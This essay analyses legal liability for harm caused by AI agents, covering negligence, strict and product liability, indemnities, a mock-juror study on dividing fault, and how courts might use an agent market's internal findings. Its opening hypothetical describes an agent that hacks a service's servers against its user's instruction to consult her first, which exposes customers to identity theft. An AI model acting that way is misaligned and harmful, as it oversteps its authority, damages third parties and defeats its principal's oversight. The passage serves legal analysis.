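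At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The hack causes more downtime, which costs Z money. It also makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. The agent's written reasoning shows it recognised that this was a high-impact action and that it should consult Alice, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

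| Party | What it might have done | Its likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed its weaknesses | It could not foresee every use |
| Provider of the browser tool | Blocked the steps that led to the hack | The tool worked as intended |
| Company Y | Tested the agent and built in human approval | Its terms warned of unexpected actions |
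| Alice | Told the agent to ask first, and watched it | She did tell it, and nobody can watch it all night |

Z and its customers would have to show that one of these parties owed them a duty of care, which is uncertain because they had no direct relationship with Y or the developer. They would also have to show that the type of harm was foreseeable. The group suggested that a court might regard hacking as too extreme a step for a personal assistant. It also accepted that every party might have taken reasonable care, in which case a negligence claim would fail.

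The law could change fastest on foreseeability. Courts generally require a defendant to have foreseen the type of harm, not the way it came about. The group's example is a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer may not have foreseen theft, but could certainly have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people's money. Blycha and colleagues go further and argue that deployers already ought to know this kind of harm can happen, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published. On that view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and no defence. After the breaches that several AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026, a developer would struggle to persuade a court that hacking by an agent was unforeseeable.

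The group also considered strict liability for a defined set of companies, such as the developer, the system's provider and the deployer. Victims could claim from any of them, or the law could name one company to pay first and recover from the others later. To limit the burden, the law might cap the amount or cover only victims within one or two "hops" of the agent. A one-hop rule would presumably let Z claim, because the agent entered its servers, but not Z's customers, who had even less chance to protect themselves.

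Singapore has not adopted any of this, and the May 2026 paper makes no policy recommendations.

### Software as a product

The European Union has gone further than Singapore or the United Kingdom. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software and AI systems as products, so their manufacturers are strictly liable for damage caused by defects. Whether a product is defective depends partly on its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

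The Directive has limited relevance to trading agents because it compensates only natural persons and excludes purely economic loss and the loss of data used for professional purposes. The company that owns the deleted records would therefore have no claim. A consumer could have a claim if an agent destroyed their family photographs, and no contract between the firms could remove it. The EU also proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but later dropped it.

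Colorado has chosen the opposite rule on shares for claims under its discrimination law when an automated system materially influenced an important decision. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a law of May 2026, effective from 1 January 2027, divides liability for these claims between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A market with members in both places can't copy a single legal rule on shares. It can agree its own rule and let members settle up afterwards, whatever a court has ordered them to pay the victim.

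### What an indemnity is worth

Vendors' standard terms often leave the customer responsible for whatever the agent does. In the Singapore example, Y's terms state that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for them. A cap on liability, such as the twelve months of fees in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms, similarly leaves the customer with losses above the cap. IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain disclaimed responsibility, all the risk would fall on users, who understand it least. Some countries, including Singapore, limit such terms.

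These terms don't bind outsiders. Z never agreed to Y's disclaimer, so Z can still sue Y. A vendor that wants protection against such claims needs an indemnity, which is a promise by the customer to reimburse the vendor for what it has to pay.

A business customer's indemnity protects a vendor only to the extent that the customer can pay. If the two are equally at fault for a $100,000 loss and are jointly and severally liable, the victim can collect the full amount from the vendor, which must then seek reimbursement from the customer.

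| Customer's assets | Vendor bears without an indemnity | Vendor bears with a full indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

The indemnity shifts the vendor's half of the loss to a rich customer, but it makes no difference against a poor one, because an ordinary claim for contribution would already have taken everything the customer had.

An indemnity can even reduce what the victim collects. Under several liability, the vendor pays its own $50,000 and the victim can claim the other $50,000 from the customer. If the customer has only $10,000, the victim collects $60,000. With an indemnity, the vendor also claims $50,000 from the customer. If a bankruptcy court treats the two claims equally, each gets $5,000, and the victim collects $55,000. A market could prevent this by ranking members' indemnity claims behind outsiders' claims, or by requiring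 insurance behind any indemnity.

Courts have also had to decide who bears a share that nobody can collect. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court divided it among the remaining defendants in proportion to their fault rather than equally, so that shares of 10 and 40 per cent became 20 and 80 per cent. Under this rule, if firm B had been rich, C's missing $40,000 would have cost A $16,000 and B $24,000, instead of $20,000 each. Nguyen and colleagues show that proportional division is much more common than equal division in modern American law. Members of a market are free to agree on a different rule among themselves.

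### How mock jurors divide the blame

All these rules require somebody to assign percentages of fault, and in American civil trials that is often a jury. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people do this when an AI system is involved. In a three-phase experiment, they gave each of 199 American participants, recruited online, two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data.

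1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself.
2. They learned that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned the liability rules and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what their percentages would mean in money.

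In the first phase, 190 participants passed the reading checks for both cases, and 69 of them (36 per cent) blamed the AI system in at least one. They did so more often when the deployer had helped cause the harm. In the data-loss case, 37 per cent of answers assigned some fault to the system, compared with 10 per cent in the weight-loss plan case.

If a deployer answers for its system, the system's share of the blame should move to the deployer. In the second phase, however, at least part of that share went to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent). Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Many of these participants had scaled up everyone's share to fill the gap, but blame still leaked beyond what such scaling would produce in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent).

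One participant first assigned 40 per cent of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the deployer, 35 to the user, 15 to the AI system and 10 to the victim. When the participant divided the fault among only the other three, the deployer's share fell to 30 per cent, while the user's rose to 45 and the victim's to 25. If the loss is $100,000, the user has no money and the award is reduced by the victim's share of the fault, the victim recovers the following amounts:

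| Rule | Deployer takes on the AI's share (10/55/35) | The participant's answer (25/30/45) |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability makes up for blame that leaks to a penniless user, but not for blame that leaks to the victim.

The last phase tested whether people would change their findings to get the result they wanted. Some rules deny compensation once the victim's fault reaches a cutoff. Under contributory negligence, for instance, a victim with any fault receives nothing, but a sympathetic juror could avoid this by reducing the victim's share to zero. Few participants did so. Among those who learned a rule with a cutoff, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned rules without one. Each of the four rules tested raised the proportion of findings favourable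 to the victim, by between 0.6 and 6.8 percentage points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Taken together, the rules raised it by 3.9 points, which was just significant.

Participants who did cross the threshold rarely admitted why. One lowered the victim's share of fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save the claim, but gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 per cent by assuming a promise about data safety that was not in the case.

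Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, and argue that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to exploit the rule. Their evidence about jurors is suggestive at best. The estimates are imprecise, and for one of the rules the data are consistent with an increase of almost 15 points. For contributory negligence, only 23 per cent of answers were close enough to the threshold to give a good test. The participants also worked alone, whereas jurors deliberate. No group repeated the exercise with the AI system still on the list, so some of the movement in the leakage figures may come from people answering the same question differently the second time.

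Even so, the results are a reason for a market to word its decisions carefully. If it finds that "C's agent was 50 per cent at fault", a jury has to decide whose fault that is and may assign some of it to the victim. The jury has much less room to do that if the market finds that "C let its agent delete files without a test run".

In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two shares, which took the employer past the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability. A court that treated an AI agent like an employee could do the same with the agent's share, though an English court probably would not, judging by the UKJT's reasoning.

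### Are the existing rules enough?

Herbosch would adjust negligence and product liability rather than replace them. The UKJT and most of the Singapore group came to a similar view, and Herbosch's comparison with medical malpractice supports it. In nearly every case described above, a victim can sue an identifiable company under existing law.

Some victims may be unable to afford to sue. Some members of the Singapore group thought proof would be far harder than in any earlier case. Checking a model may require reviewing its training data as well as its code, and a claimant may be unable to get either. A seriously injured patient may find a lawyer to take the case, but a shop that has lost $400 to a faulty agent will not, and one agent could cause thousands of losses of that size.

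Blycha and colleagues argue for new structures for roughly this reason. They write that present technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or on whose authority it acted. Courts answer those questions slowly and after the event. Blycha and colleagues also warn that strict liability would discourage firms from using agents unless the firms could manage and insure the risk. They propose the register and live legal checks that they are designing, so they have an interest in this account of the problem.

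The two positions differ less than they seem to. Herbosch is mainly concerned with the rules that decide who pays, and Blycha and colleagues with the records and procedures that make those rules usable. A legislature could leave negligence as it is and still require operators to register agents and keep logs. The Singapore group suggested measures of this kind for consumers: a quick and simple forum for disputes, duties to keep records, and presumptions that help claimants with proof. An internal regime can provide all three to its members without a statute.

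### What a court would do with an internal finding

Suppose the market has investigated the deletion, assigned 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the fault to A, B and C, and published its reasons. The owner of the records rejects the market's offer and sues. The finding could matter to the court in several ways.

A market's internal finding could serve as evidence in court, but the signed logs and permissions behind it are likely to be worth more, since a judge has to decide the case independently. English courts are particularly strict about this. Under *Hollington v. Hewthorn* (1943), an earlier court's conclusion is generally not evidence of the facts in a later civil case. But in *Rogers v. Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal admitted an official report on a fatal plane crash because it contained factual evidence and the opinions of expert investigators. A market's findings would be more likely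 to count if they were written like accident reports, with the data, the methods and the investigators' qualifications.

An agent's written reasoning calls for more caution, because it may not give the real cause of what the agent did. In Alice's case, the reasoning seemed to show that the agent had understood her instructions and overridden them, so better instructions would have made no difference.

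Members also risk having their own reports used against them in court. If C reports its agent's accident to the market, it saves a few thousand dollars on its penalty but gives the owner of the records an admission to use in a $100,000 claim. A promise of confidentiality among members would not necessarily stop a judge from ordering C to hand over the report. Members could safely be candid only if the market paid the outsider's claim from its fund or insured it.

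The market's rules might also help a court decide what reasonable care requires. Whittaker explains that, for professionals, English courts look at what competent members of the profession ordinarily do, using experts and guidance from professional bodies. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has already issued guidance on using AI. If every serious operator tests a deletion on a copy first, C's failure to do so would count heavily against it.

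C could follow the rules and still be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry did not carry them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt available precautions. A market of agents could be slow too, and its members have a reason to write lenient rules if outsiders can use strict ones against them.

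An arbitral award is the strongest form a finding can take. If A, B and C agreed in writing to arbitrate, a court will normally enforce the award without rehearing the dispute. Under the New York Convention of 1958, which more than 170 countries have joined, courts also enforce foreign awards. They can refuse if, for example, a party had no proper chance to present its case, the arbitrator decided something outside the agreement, or enforcement would violate public policy. A decision that software makes in two seconds, with no hearing and no reasons, would be open to challenge on the first ground. Whether a program can be an arbitrator is also unsettled, so a market should let a losing member take the case to a human.

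The award would still not bind the owner of the records, who never agreed to arbitrate. The owner can agree after the loss, and the market can encourage this by paying quickly. Suppose the owner has an 80 per cent chance of winning in court, would collect $60,000 if it won, and would spend $15,000 on lawyers either way. Its lawsuit is worth $33,000 on average, after a wait of perhaps two years. An immediate payment of $40,000 in return for dropping all claims against A, B and C would be better for the owner and would cost the firms less than losing in court.

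The release has to name all three firms. If C alone settled, the owner could still pursue A and B, and in England A and B could then claim a contribution from C despite its settlement. The market's rules can prevent such contribution claims, because A and B, as members, can promise in advance not to claim from a member that has settled on approved terms.
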